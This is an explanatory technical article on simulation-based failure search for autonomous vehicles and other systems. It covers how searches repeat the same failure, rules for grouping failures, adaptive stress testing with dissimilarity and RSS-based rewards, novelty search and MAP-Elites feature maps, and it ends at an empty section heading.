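# Finding, grouping and fixing distinct failures in simulation-based testing of autonomous systems

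## Why failure search repeats itself and what makes two failures distinct

Simulation-based testing runs an autonomous system in a virtual environment to find situations in which it fails. The system may be a self-driving car's software, an aircraft's autopilot or a camera that monitors a driver's face. Engineers use simulation because dangerous failures are rare in real operation and too risky to stage. Nobody can write down every difficult situation by hand, so engineers leave most of the work to a failure search, a program that varies the simulated situation from run to run until the system breaks one of its requirements. Failure search is also called falsification in the technical literature.

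Failure searches tend to return the same failure many times. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, the search can move the pedestrian ten centimetres or repaint a house across the street and count each result as a new collision. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) notes that changing the colour of an object that never comes into view can add a traffic violation to the count. These copies take time to simulate and review. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) puts the run time of a single scenario at seconds to tens of seconds, and an engineer then has to look at each failure. Removing the copies requires a rule for when two failures are the same, but the several rules in use classify some failures differently.

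### The parts of a simulated test

The system under test is the driving, flying or perception system whose failures the engineers are looking for. The simulator computes how the world around that system changes, including other cars, pedestrians, wind and sensor noise. A disturbance is anything in that world that the tester may vary. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) writes a simulation run as s = f(x), where x is a series of disturbances, f is the simulation and s is the record of every state from start to finish.

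The requirement is a property that s must have. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A failure, or counterexample, is one run that violates the requirement. For a perception system that judges single images, a failure is one image with a wrong output.

Each disturbance x also has a probability density p(x), which describes how likely it is in real operation. Engineers derive p(x) from expert judgment or data. A tester can then aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the total probability of failure. A single x is enough to achieve either of the first two goals.

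Random sampling draws disturbances from p(x) and keeps the runs that fail. It finds failures in proportion to their probability, but often takes too much computation. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran two billion simulated lunar landings to collect about a thousand failures, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

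Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate situations, scores each by how near it came to a failure, and breeds the next generation by mutating and recombining the best. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose disturbances step by step and rewards it for making the system fail. Adaptive stress testing, a version of this method that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, also rewards the agent for choosing likely disturbances.

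Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both need a score that can guide them before they find the first failure. Testers often use the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between two vehicles during a run. A more general score is robustness, which is large when a run stays far from violating the requirement, shrinks as the run gets closer to violating it, and is negative when the run violates it.

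### Failures without a fault

An autonomous car can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers such hazards, for instance when a sensor cannot interpret the surroundings. The older ISO 26262 series covers malfunctioning electronics and software.

The standard's term for the weakness in such a system is functional insufficiency, and there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the makers' description of the task, such as a missing rule for an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the short range of a sensor or a lack of computing power. Either can go unnoticed for years until something in the traffic situation activates it.

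ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. Several conditions can build up gradually, and one or more of them can activate a single insufficiency. In the standard's example, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the emergency braking system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. The example doesn't specify that circumstance, which might have been glare, the height of the sign or a bend in the road. Identifying it is most of the work, because a failure search returns a run with a crash in it, and the triggering condition is somewhere among that run's hundreds of settings. ISO calls a suspected condition a "potential triggering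 condition" until someone has established that it can initiate the reaction.

### An optimiser that misses half the answer

An example with one disturbance, x, shows why a search can work perfectly and still repeat itself. Let x follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system fails if x is above 2 (mode A) or below −3 (mode B). Here, "failure mode" means only a separate region of failing disturbances, with no claim about causes.

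| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing region | x > 2 | x < −3 |
| Density p(x) at the edge of the region | 0.0540 | 0.0044 |
| Probability per run | 2.28% | 0.135% |
| Share of all failures | 94.4% | 5.6% |

The density is highest at zero and falls on both sides, so the most likely failure in each region lies at its edge. The density at 2 is about 12 times the density at −3. A search for the most likely failure therefore returns a point just above 2, even if the tester runs it a hundred times with different random seeds. The optimiser is working correctly, but it never finds mode B because the tester asked only for the most likely failure.

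Random sampling does find failures in B, in proportion to B's share of all failures. Each randomly drawn failure belongs to A with probability 0.944, so the chance that 25 of them all belong to A is 0.944^25, or about 24%. A tester needs about 52 failures for a 95% chance of finding at least one in B. Since only about one run in 41 fails, that takes roughly 2,200 runs, which is quick when each run only evaluates a formula but slow in a driving simulator.

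A search can also be guided by closeness to failure instead of likelihood. The margin of a run is then the distance from x to the nearer edge, the smaller of 2 − x and x + 3. It is greatest at x = −0.5. A search that starts from the undisturbed case, x = 0, and always moves to shrink the margin will go right and end in A every time. Only starting points below −0.5 lead to B, and about 31% of random starts lie there. Random restarts would therefore let this search find B as well, if the tester thinks to use them.

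A search can keep finding the same kind of failure even when another kind is equally likely. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) consider a bell curve with equally likely failures above 5 and below −5. They point out that a single chain of samples, in which each new sample starts from the last, may stay on one side permanently. They ran 10 chains from different starting points on one test problem and 20 on another.

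The effect is large in less artificial simulations. In the 2024 lunar lander study, Delecki's group added noise to the lander's readings of its own position and orientation, and counted a touchdown outside the pad as a failure. After training, 91% of the runs that adaptive stress testing produced were failures, but they came close to only about 3% of a reference set of failures from random sampling. The group's own method, a generative model that learns to imitate the whole spread of failures, produced failures in 67% of its runs and came close to 88% of the reference set. A tester who only counted failures would prefer adaptive stress testing. The comparison is a little unfair to that method, since it is meant to find the likeliest failure and was scored on covering all of them. But testers who use such a tool to learn what can go wrong need coverage.

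### Copying, smooth rewards and old failures

Evolutionary search tends to produce copies of the failures it finds. Once a candidate fails, its mutated offspring fail too, score well and crowd out the rest. Many such algorithms also keep the best parents alongside the offspring, so a good early find stays in the population. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), who worked on cameras inside cars, mention in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* a search that gets stuck on pictures of blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, though eye colour makes no difference to the output. The copies share the cause of the failure and also the incidental appearance of their common ancestor.

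A smooth reward has a similar effect for a different reason. When the score is miss distance, a learning agent that controls a pedestrian gains a little each time it brings the pedestrian nearer to the car. If it starts to succeed from the left, each small refinement of that approach improves its score, while finding a collision from the right takes many runs with worse scores. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) makes the same criticism of methods that follow the gradient of the score, because they search locally and a designer needs the distribution of possible failures. It proposes sampling from that distribution instead.

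Testers also cause repetition when they start from known failures. AutoFuzz, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, begins with a type of driving scene that already involves violations. These scenes are modelled on the most common crash types in American road statistics, such as a leading car stopping suddenly near a junction. Such crashes are worth testing because they hurt people, but whatever the search finds is a variation on a crash type that was already listed.

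Finally, failure search repeats itself because scenarios have so many attributes. Cheng and colleagues note that a complex scenario can have hundreds or even thousands. If a failure depends on three of them, changing any other attribute yields another "new" failure.

### Four ways for two failures to be the same

Comparing inputs takes the least computation: two failures are the same if their settings nearly coincide. Zhong and colleagues count a violation as unique only if its scene differs from the scenes of other violations by more than a user-chosen threshold. Testers can apply this rule before running a simulation. However, the distance between two settings is a poor guide to whether their differences matter. Enough irrelevant changes will make a repeat of the same failure count as unique, while in one of the paper's examples a small change in the speed of the car ahead separates a crash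 from a safe run.

Another rule compares behaviour. Cheng and colleagues cut the record of each drive into short overlapping windows, group similar windows, and describe a drive as a sequence of these groups, so a crash while overtaking differs from a crash while turning a corner. Other tools compare failures after the search has ended. *scenoRITA* (2021) extracts eight features at the first instant of each collision and groups similar collisions. *Dynasto* (2026) compares the whole run up to the failure, including events such as braking and accelerating, and calls a group of similar runs a "failure mode". These choices affect the number of distinct failures counted, since comparing only the moment of collision can group a car that braked too late with one that never braked, if they strike at the same speed and angle.

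Behaviour is also an effect, and different causes can produce the same behaviour. One car hits the vehicle ahead because its camera missed it, and another because its planning software predicted that the vehicle would pull away. The records of the two crashes may look almost alike.

Safety engineers often care most about whether two failures have the same triggering condition. If a low sun behind a road sign makes a car brake on an empty highway and swerve on a busy one, the behaviour differs but the triggering condition is the same. Grouping failures by triggering condition is the only rule that yields a description usable outside the simulator, for example to keep the car off certain roads at certain hours.

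Finally, two failures can share a defect, meaning that one fix removes both. Repair teams want to know this, but it is the hardest kind of similarity to establish. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) reports an attempt to trace driving violations to their causes inside the system. The researchers knew of no collection of violations with established causes and could reconstruct only a few cases from reported bugs, so they planted faults in the software to produce violations with known causes. The paper lists as a limitation that planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

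The defect rule can also group failures differently from the other three. In the pendulum experiment of Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, a controller holds a pendulum upright, but the motor is too weak to bring it back once it leans about half a radian to either side. Falling left and falling right differ in input, in behaviour and in the push that triggers them, but a stronger motor would help against both. A single failure can also involve more than one defect. ISO describes insufficiencies that are dangerous only in combination with an insufficiency in another element. For example, a detector might mislabel signs and a planner might trust a single detection. Repairing either would prevent the accident, so the failure has no unique defect.

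Distinct failures are even harder to tell apart in learned systems. Zhong and colleagues further trained a learning-based driving controller on the violations that AutoFuzz had found, and the number of violations then fell by 75 to 100%. Such training adjusts many of the controller's parameters at once, so it can remove failures that have little to do with each other. In that case, the fact that one fix removes two failures is weak evidence that they are the same.

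### Three tests of a named condition

After grouping failures, a researcher may propose a rule about the scene as the condition for a group. One example from Fahmy and colleagues is that the driver's head turns by more than 60 degrees while the light comes in at more than 45 degrees. Their method and the vocabulary of ISO 21448 suggest three tests that such a rule should pass before anyone calls it a triggering condition.

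Scenes that meet the condition must fail much more often than scenes in general. In the two-mode example, 2.4% of all runs fail, compared with about 14% of runs with x above 1 and 100% of runs with x above 2. Runs with x above 1 are more likely to fail, but that rule is too wide because about six in seven of the runs it covers are harmless. There is no agreed threshold for "much more often", so a study that reports a failure rate for its rule must also report the overall rate. New scenes are better evidence than the ones used to derive the rule, since a rule will usually fit its own examples.

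Similar scenes that do not meet the condition must mostly pass. For example, the pictures that match the rule "blue eyes and head turned 45 degrees" might all fail, so the rule would do well on failure rate alone. But if the pictures still fail when only the eye colour is changed to brown, eye colour does not belong in the rule. Fahmy and colleagues deliberately generate pictures that resemble the failing ones but get a correct output. The test also catches rules that are too narrow. In the two-mode example, the rule "above 2.5" has a failure rate of 100%, but the runs between 2 and 2.5 also fail, and the rule covers only a quarter of all failures.

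*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight openly available autopilots for rationality, which means that an autopilot that passes a difficult test also passes an easier version of it. Most of the eight lacked this property or a related one, determinacy, which means that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre also completes it from any state along the way. With such systems, the border between failing and passing scenes is irregular, so a few neighbouring scenes can mislead in either direction, and a researcher has to compare failure rates over many of them.

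Engineers must also be able to estimate how often the condition occurs in real operation. Fahmy and colleagues call this the probability of exposure, for example the probability that a shadow partly covers a driver's face while her head is turned. The estimate helps engineers decide what to repair first. In the two-mode example, removing A alone lowers the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.135%, while removing B alone hardly changes it, though B may still come first if its accidents are far worse. A rule based on quantities that exist only inside the software, such as the activation of certain neurons, does not meet this requirement, because nobody can observe how often they occur on a road. The estimate can be no more accurate than the model of the disturbances used to make it.

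A condition can pass all three tests and still not be a triggering condition. For example, if another car cuts in two metres ahead at highway speed, the system under test will crash nearly every time. It will mostly cope with wider gaps, and traffic data could show how often drivers cut in this close. But no car could have braked in time, so the crash doesn't reveal an insufficiency in the system under test. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios produce such situations and therefore reject systems without justification. To prevent this, they check that some manoeuvre within the vehicle's normal abilities would have avoided the accident in each scenario.

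## Rewarding dissimilar collisions at a simulated pedestrian crossing

Adaptive stress testing often returns collisions that no car could have avoided, and it tends to return the same one repeatedly. In one simulated street scene, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped in all 25 collisions it returned. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the method's reward to address both problems. They added a bonus for collisions unlike those already found, and in a separate experiment they counted only collisions in which the car had broken a set of driving rules.

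### The reward for a likely collision

The learning agent in adaptive stress testing receives a reward after each disturbance it chooses and is trained to maximize its total reward over a run. This type of step-by-step problem is called a Markov decision process.

The simulator 𝒮 needs only three operations. Initialize(𝒮) resets it to a starting state. Step(𝒮, a) applies the disturbance a for one time step and returns a flag that shows whether the car has failed. IsTerminal(𝒮) checks whether the run has ended. The tester supplies the set of failure states, E, and the maximum duration of a run, T.

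The agent doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The disturbances account for everything random in a run, so the same sequence of disturbances always leads to the same state and can be used to identify it. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used this property in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, when they carried the method over from aircraft to cars. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead give the agent a memory of past observations, because their linked simulators expose only part of the state. Their agent steers several ships against one with a collision-avoidance system.

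Corso and Du's group reused a scene from Koren's group in which a car approaches a crosswalk. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, controls the car. Koren's group had modified it to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops for people crossing but does not respond to anyone still on the pavement.

The state of each car or pedestrian is (v_x, v_y, x, y), its velocity and position along the road (x) and across it (y). The disturbance for pedestrian i has six parts:

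a(i) = (a_x, a_y, n_vx, n_vy, n_x, n_y)

Here a_x and a_y are the components of the pedestrian's acceleration. The four n terms are errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's velocity and position. Accelerations range from −1 to 1 and errors from 0 to 1. The agent can therefore cause a collision by steering the pedestrian, corrupting the car's measurements, or both.

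The reward R(s) takes one of three values:

- 0 if s is in E, which means that the car has failed.
- −α − β𝒟(r_v, r_p) if time T is up and the car has not failed. 𝒟(r_v, r_p) is the distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian, α is 10,000 and β is 1,000.
- −ℳ(a | s) at every other time step. ℳ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbance a lies from the expected one, in units of its usual spread.

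A run that ends with the pedestrian two metres from the car loses 12,000 points at the last step. A run that ends in a collision loses only the points deducted for the disturbances that led to it, perhaps 60 in total, so any plausible collision outscores any miss. The distance term guides the agent until it has caused its first collision.

Among collisions, the one with the least unusual disturbances scores highest. But the Mahalanobis distance is only a rough proxy for probability. In the pedestrian model of Koren's group, lateral acceleration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A pedestrian can gain the same sideways speed from one push of 0.3 or from three pushes of 0.1. Both lose 3 points, but the three small pushes are about 20 times as likely under the normal distribution (e³ ≈ 20). *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends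 a penalty based on the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Logarithms add where probabilities multiply, so the total would rank whole runs by likelihood.

The same paper acknowledges that the method is "susceptible to local convergence", meaning it can settle on a good failure and miss a better one. More training would not add variety either, as in the two-mode example. Lipkis and Agogino noted in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023) that the top solutions then "will all be minor variations of the optimum".

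The penalty for sensor errors probably explains why the optimum was a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Koren's group found that sensor errors were close to zero in the most likely collisions, since the penalties for small errors add up over a long run. But a car with accurate measurements sees the pedestrian and stops, so a collision can then happen only if the pedestrian walks into the car.

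### A bonus for unlike paths

Corso and Du's group left the two penalties alone and changed the reward for a failure, which had been zero. The new reward depends on how far the paths in the run lie from those in earlier failures. Two runs may differ in length, so the calculation first cuts each path into n consecutive segments and replaces each segment with the average of its points, its centre. The dissimilarity of two paths τ1 and τ2 is the average distance between matching centres:

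D(τ1, τ2) = (1/n) · Σ ‖c1_i − c2_i‖, summed over i = 1 to n

This D is a different quantity from the 𝒟 in the penalty for a miss. The reward for a failure is then

R_TD(s) = (γ/μ) · Σ D(t_s, t_i), summed over i = 1 to μ

Here t_s is the path of the run that has just failed, and t_1 to t_μ are the highest-scoring failures found so far. The tester chooses the weight γ and the number of failures the search should return, k. The value of μ is the smaller of k and the number of failures already found. For the first failure, μ is zero and the formula is undefined, so a program has to treat that case separately.

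Three pedestrian paths and n = 2 are enough to work through the calculation by hand. The car comes from the left along y = 0, and positions are in metres.

| Path | Points | Centres of the two segments |
|---|---|---|
| A, straight across | (0, −3), (0, −2), (0, −1), (0, 0) | (0, −2.5) and (0, −0.5) |
| B, veers toward the car | (0, −3), (0, −2.5), (0, −2), (−2, −1), (−3, −0.5), (−4, 0) | (0, −2.5) and (−3, −0.5) |
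| C, from the opposite kerb | (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) and (0, 0.5) |

Suppose the search has found A and B and now finds C. The centres of C lie 5 and 1 metres from those of A, so D(C, A) = 3. They lie 5 and 3.16 metres from those of B, so D(C, B) = 4.08. The average is 3.54, and with γ = 10 the bonus for C is 35.4. If the search had instead found a copy of A shifted ten centimetres to the right, its distances to A and B would be 0.1 and 1.6, the average 0.85 and the bonus 8.5.

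The difference is 26.9 points, so C outscores the copy unless the penalty for its disturbances is at least 26.9 points larger. The weight γ therefore sets how much distance counts relative to likelihood, and a large γ produces more varied but less likely failures. Corso and colleagues report neither γ nor n, and they don't compare the likelihood of the failures found with and without the bonus, so it is unknown how much realism was lost in gaining variety.

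Averaging over the whole list also makes the bonus discourage repeats of common failures much more than repeats of rare ones. If the list holds nine copies of A and one of C, an exact repeat of C has an average distance of 2.7 and still earns a large bonus, while a repeat of A has an average distance of 0.3. Novelty search, which rewards being unlike earlier results, usually avoids this by averaging over only the nearest results.

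### Two cars and two pedestrians

The test scene has two pedestrians, one on each side of the crosswalk. Each starts three metres from the middle of the lane and walks toward it at 0.5 metres per second. The lead car is 20 metres away, travelling at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h), and a second car follows 17 metres behind it at a slightly higher speed. The lead car can stop in time by braking at about 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

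A failure occurs when the lead car and a pedestrian, or the two cars, come within half a metre of each other. (The printed condition for pedestrians uses the distance along the road "or" across it, which, taken literally, would count a car driving past someone on the pavement.) The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends most of its runs on the promising branches. It ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures both times.

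| Kind of failure | Plain reward | Reward with path bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The bonus worked as Corso and Du's group intended. Entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread over the kinds, rises from 0 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfectly even split. But 15 of the 25 failures are still the collision that the car could not avoid, so an engineer who looked only at the entropy would overestimate how much they could learn about the car from the new list.

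The search could return at most 25 failures, so the plain search may have found other kinds of failure that scored too low to make its list. The researchers report only one list for each reward, so it is unclear how much the split of 15, 4 and 6 would change with a different random seed.

It is also unclear how many kinds of failure the scene contains, since the table lists only the three that were found. A large random sample would provide a reference, as it did in the lunar lander study. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) built one in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* for a four-way intersection with a self-driving car and one other vehicle. They needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 failures when the other vehicle came from the south, but only 2.5 million to collect 1,892 when it came from the north. The whole sample took three weeks on a computer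 cluster. Delecki and colleagues needed only six million runs and about four days for a simpler intersection, so a reference sample for the crosswalk might have been feasible.

The bigger weakness is that the distance between paths doesn't show whether two collisions have different causes. In the worked example, A and C could both end with a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, but from opposite kerbs. They are three metres apart by the formula and earn a large bonus, but an engineer would learn the same thing from both. Conversely, a pedestrian might walk the same path in two runs, while the car stops properly in one and brakes late in the other because of a measurement error. The distance between the pedestrian paths would be zero, so the difference would count only if the comparison included the car's path. The formula compares one path with another, and the paper doesn't explain how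 to apply it to a scene with four moving agents.

The reward doesn't label the failures, so the three kinds in the table come from sorting the results afterwards. This sorting can go wrong. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), a study of how to shorten failing tests, lists wrongly grouped failures among the threats to its own results. Corso and Du's group call their three kinds "failure modes", so a failure mode here is a pattern of who came too close to whom and who caused it. The label "second car follows too closely" describes what the car did, whereas a triggering condition would describe the situation that led to it, such as a lead car braking hard when the gap behind it is short. Corso and Du's group didn't propose such conditions or report how often failures occur when one holds and when it doesn't.

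### Counting only the car's own mistakes

Koren's group had already found unavoidable collisions. They tested three versions of the crosswalk scene, and in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. In the third, a single pedestrian started further from the road and was hit with almost no unusual movement. The car was at fault because it ignores people until they step off the kerb, which leaves it very little time to react. Walking straight into the road without stopping is close to a usable triggering condition, since traffic observers could count how often people do it. Koren's group suggested extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb but didn't test this repair.

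Lee and colleagues describe a variant of the method, differential adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An engineer could use it to compare the car before and after the repair and see whether the change introduced new collisions.

Koren's group also proposed to narrow E to collisions for which the car was responsible. Corso and Du's group did this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS defines a safe distance along the road. For a car moving at speed v1 behind someone who moves at v2 in the same direction, it is

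d = v1·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v1 + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·a_min) − v2² / (2·a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a_acc the largest allowed acceleration, a_min the braking that the car must at least apply, and a_max the hardest braking possible. With the values used in the experiment (ρ = 0 and a_min = 0.7 g), a car at 11.1 metres per second needs 9 metres to someone who isn't moving along the road. A response time of one second would raise that to about 22 metres. The researchers set the response time to zero because the simulated car has no built-in delay, and they advise industrial users to choose these values with care.

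RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The distance that became too short last determines the proper response. If a pedestrian is already in the car's lane and the gap along the road becomes too short, the car must brake at 0.7 g or harder. If the car is already alongside and the pedestrian approaches from the side, the car only has to stop any sideways movement. The car is therefore not to blame if it keeps straight and a pedestrian walks into its side as it passes.

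The share of time steps in which the car responded improperly is f_imp. Only collisions in which f_imp exceeds a threshold, f_crit, count as failures under the new reward:

E_RSS = {τ : τ ∈ E and f_imp(τ) > f_crit}

The penalty for a run that ends without such a failure becomes −α − β·f_imp(τ), where f_imp replaces the distance between car and pedestrian. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because it gives lower scores to runs in which the car drove worse, the opposite of the stated aim.

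The experiment simulated one car and one pedestrian, and trained an agent with trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small, controlled steps. After training with each reward, Corso and Du's group drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from the agent and kept those that ended in a collision. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in the most common collisions. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

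This is good evidence that the filter steers the search toward the car's own mistakes, though the agent was trained to produce such collisions. The researchers show the results as a distribution and don't give the number of collisions in the 1,000 runs. They also didn't measure how varied the collisions were, so the agent might have triggered the same mistake every time. Combining the RSS filter with the path bonus would address this, but they left it to future work.

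A car may also satisfy RSS despite having a weakness. In another of the paper's examples, the car brakes hard and responds properly at every time step but still hits the pedestrian. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing someone approach the kerb. RSS evaluates the car's response once the situation has become dangerous, so it can miss a failure to anticipate the danger.

### Other ways to find varied failures

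Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also added driving knowledge to the reward and used Monte Carlo tree search on a crosswalk scene. They too report finding more diverse failures than with the plain method. Both had worked on the paper with Corso, so their result is more a continuation of that work than an independent confirmation.

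Lipkis and Agogino still search for likely failures but vary the starting state. The tree search finds collisions from one starting state, and its results don't carry over to any other. Their agent instead learns a single failure policy, a rule that gives the most damaging likely disturbance for any state. Different starting states can then lead to different failures without further training.

They also use the policy to estimate how often failures occur, using importance sampling. They run the simulation many times with disturbances close to those the policy recommends, which makes failures common. To correct for this bias, they weight each failure by the probability of its disturbances in normal operation divided by their probability in these runs.

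The test case was a small aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to the left or right of the runway's centre line. The aircraft doesn't steer at all, so its true probability of failure can be calculated, and is 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs, the policy had learned both kinds of failure. Ten million further runs gave an estimate of 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low. Random sampling would have needed more than a trillion runs for each failure. But the standard deviation of the estimate was 1.378 × 10⁻¹³, so the estimate is less than three standard deviations from zero.

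The policy finds both kinds of failure because an aircraft that starts left of the line is most likely to end up too far left, and one that starts right of it is most likely to end up too far right. Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that the policy finds only the most likely failure from any one starting state. At the crosswalk, a pedestrian walking into a stopped car might be the most likely failure from nearly every starting state, and the policy would then return little else. Their proof that the policy captures every failure mode covers only failure regions that overlap with the starting states, so it doesn't apply to the crosswalk, where no run starts with a collision.

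*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to drive a car that makes the vehicles behind it crash into each other while it stays safe itself. The paper compared this agent with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a random sampler toward its most successful results, in a single-lane platoon and on a multi-lane highway. It scored the variety of failures separately from their number, using discrepancy and dispersion. These measure how unevenly the failures fill a space of features such as which vehicles collided, so lower values mean more variety.

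| Scene and method | Failures per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Discrepancy | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 0.111 | 0.954 |
| Platoon, reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| Highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 0.092 | 0.852 |
| Highway, reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 0.147 | 0.830 |

In the platoon, reinforcement learning found a fifth as many failures as cross-entropy, but they were slightly more varied by both measures. On the highway it found more failures per run, and each method did better on one of the two measures of variety. Runs with the learned agent take two to three times as long, so cross-entropy found about two and a half times as many highway failures per hour. The agent's highway crashes were more severe by the researchers' risk score (0.402 against 0.233). The variety scores are based partly on the speed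 at impact and the share of hard steering, which describe how a crash unfolded rather than what caused it.

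## Novelty search and feature maps for lane keeping and digit recognition

The crosswalk search still looked for likely collisions, with a bonus for dissimilar paths. Novelty search scores each result only by how much it differs from earlier ones. Other methods keep severity in the score but divide the possible tests into a grid, called a feature map, and look for the worst case in each cell. Researchers have used feature maps to test a digit classifier, lane-keeping software and walking robots.

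### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, developed novelty search because a score that rewards closeness to a goal can be deceptive, meaning that it leads the search into a dead end. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which a score based on the distance between them would penalize.

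Novelty search replaces the score with the average distance to the k most similar earlier results:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the behaviour of the new candidate and μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive, which stores any result whose ρ exceeds a set minimum. The archive keeps the search from returning to behaviours the population has left. The tester chooses dist and finds a good k by trial.

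The choice of k affects the bonus for repeating a rare failure. At the crosswalk, an exact repeat of the rare path C still earned a bonus of 2.7. With k = 1, it would earn nothing. With k = 3, it would earn 2, since only one of its three nearest neighbours is a copy.

In the two-mode example, a search that shrinks the margin from x = 0 always ends in mode A, above 2, and misses mode B, below −3. Novelty search can escape this local peak. Suppose a novelty search with k = 1 has visited 0, 1 and 2. It gives 3 and −1 the same score, so it spreads in both directions and eventually reaches mode B. It would also carry on to x = 10, which fails but will practically never occur, so a tester has to limit the search to plausible disturbances.

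Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. It found a successful controller in significantly fewer attempts than the same evolutionary algorithm did when rewarded for getting close to the exit. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further. They recommend it for deceptive problems in which behaviour is easy to describe and the setting limits how many behaviours are possible.

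### One worst case per cell

MAP-Elites, the method behind most feature maps, keeps the score but makes each candidate compete only with similar ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows:

1. The user chooses a score and a few features, and divides each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form the cells of a grid.
2. The program generates random candidates, runs them, and places each in the cell that matches its features. If several land in one cell, it keeps the one with the best score.
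3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy of the occupant.
4. It runs the copy and finds its cell. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or the occupant has a worse score, and otherwise discards it. Then it returns to step 3 until the time is up.

In testing, the "best" candidate is the one on which the system does worst. Suppose the candidates are roads with a lane 4 metres wide, and the score is the margin, the smallest distance from the car's centre to the lane's edge. The margin is 2 metres if the car stays in the middle and negative if its centre leaves the lane. The features are the number of turns and the sharpest bend. Three random roads fill three cells, with margins of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 metres.

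| | Gentle bends | Medium bends | Sharp bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns | 1.5 | empty | empty |
| Some turns | empty | 0.9 | empty |
| Many turns | empty | 0.8 (update 1) | 0.3, then −0.4 (update 2) |

In update 1, the program picks the road with a margin of 0.9 and adds turns to a copy of it. The copy has a margin of 0.8 and goes into an empty cell. In update 2, the program picks this new road and tightens a bend in a copy. The car now leaves the lane, with a margin of −0.4, and the failing road replaces the one with a margin of 0.3. In update 3, the program picks the 0.8 road again and tightens a different bend. The car leaves the lane again, but the margin is −0.2, so the program discards the road.

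Update 2 found a failure by changing a fairly harmless road, whereas a search that bred only from the most severe candidate would have started from the road with 0.3. Update 3 shows a drawback of the map, which no longer records the failure at the other bend. That failure may have had a different cause.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because it is impossible to fill or because the search missed it. An empty cell is therefore not evidence that the system is safe there.

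### DeepHyperion's axes

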